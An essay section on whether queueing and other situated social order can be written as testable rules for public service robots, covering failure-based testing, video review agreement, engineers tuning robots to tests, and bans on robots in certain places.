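### Can situated order be written as rules?

An ethnomethodologist would object that this example defines a queue from the outside, when the people in it decide who belongs. A man who steps away to read the menu is still in line if the woman behind him agrees. Three people standing near a till may not be queuing, but a family waiting for a fourth. No set of distances and angles can cover every case. Pelikan and colleagues also warn that the changing activities of a public place can clash with a computer's fixed rules.

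A test can catch failures even though, as the objection says, competence can't be fully defined. A driving examiner can fail a learner for going through a red light without being able to write down everything good driving involves. Similarly, a tester who sees a robot drive between two people waiting at a till has found a failure, even if nobody can list all the ways to behave well near a queue. Passing means much less than failing, because a pass shows only that certain failures are rare under certain conditions.

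The objector can reply that what counts as a failure also depends on the situation. Someone in the queue may have waved the robot through with a gesture that the camera barely caught. So several people should review each apparent breach on video, including the seconds before it, and the tester should report how often they disagree. In the study by Munje and colleagues, the most popular answer to a question matched only 74% of people's answers on average. Reviewers will probably agree more often about whether a robot split a queue, but testers should check this in a pilot, and the requirement isn't ready to use if reviewers often disagree.

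Engineers may also design their robots for the test. A robot tuned to recognise three people in a line might pass and then drive through a loose crowd waiting for a bus, where everyone knows who came first although nobody is standing in line. Testers can keep some scenes secret and replace them regularly. They can also turn problems found in the field into scenarios for later tests, as Francis and colleagues recommend. Each of the airport clips in which a robot got in people's way could become a scenario, though the list would never be complete.

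Some places may change too quickly for any practical list of tests to cover. Pelikan and colleagues suggest that their framework can also support keeping robots out of a place, for instance during a large event. Customers would lose the service for a time, and a company could reasonably ask for evidence that its robots cause trouble there. But keeping robots out is much easier to check than good conduct in a crowd. If a city bans robots from the street outside a school between 8:15 and 9:00, an inspector needs only their location records to see whether the company has complied.
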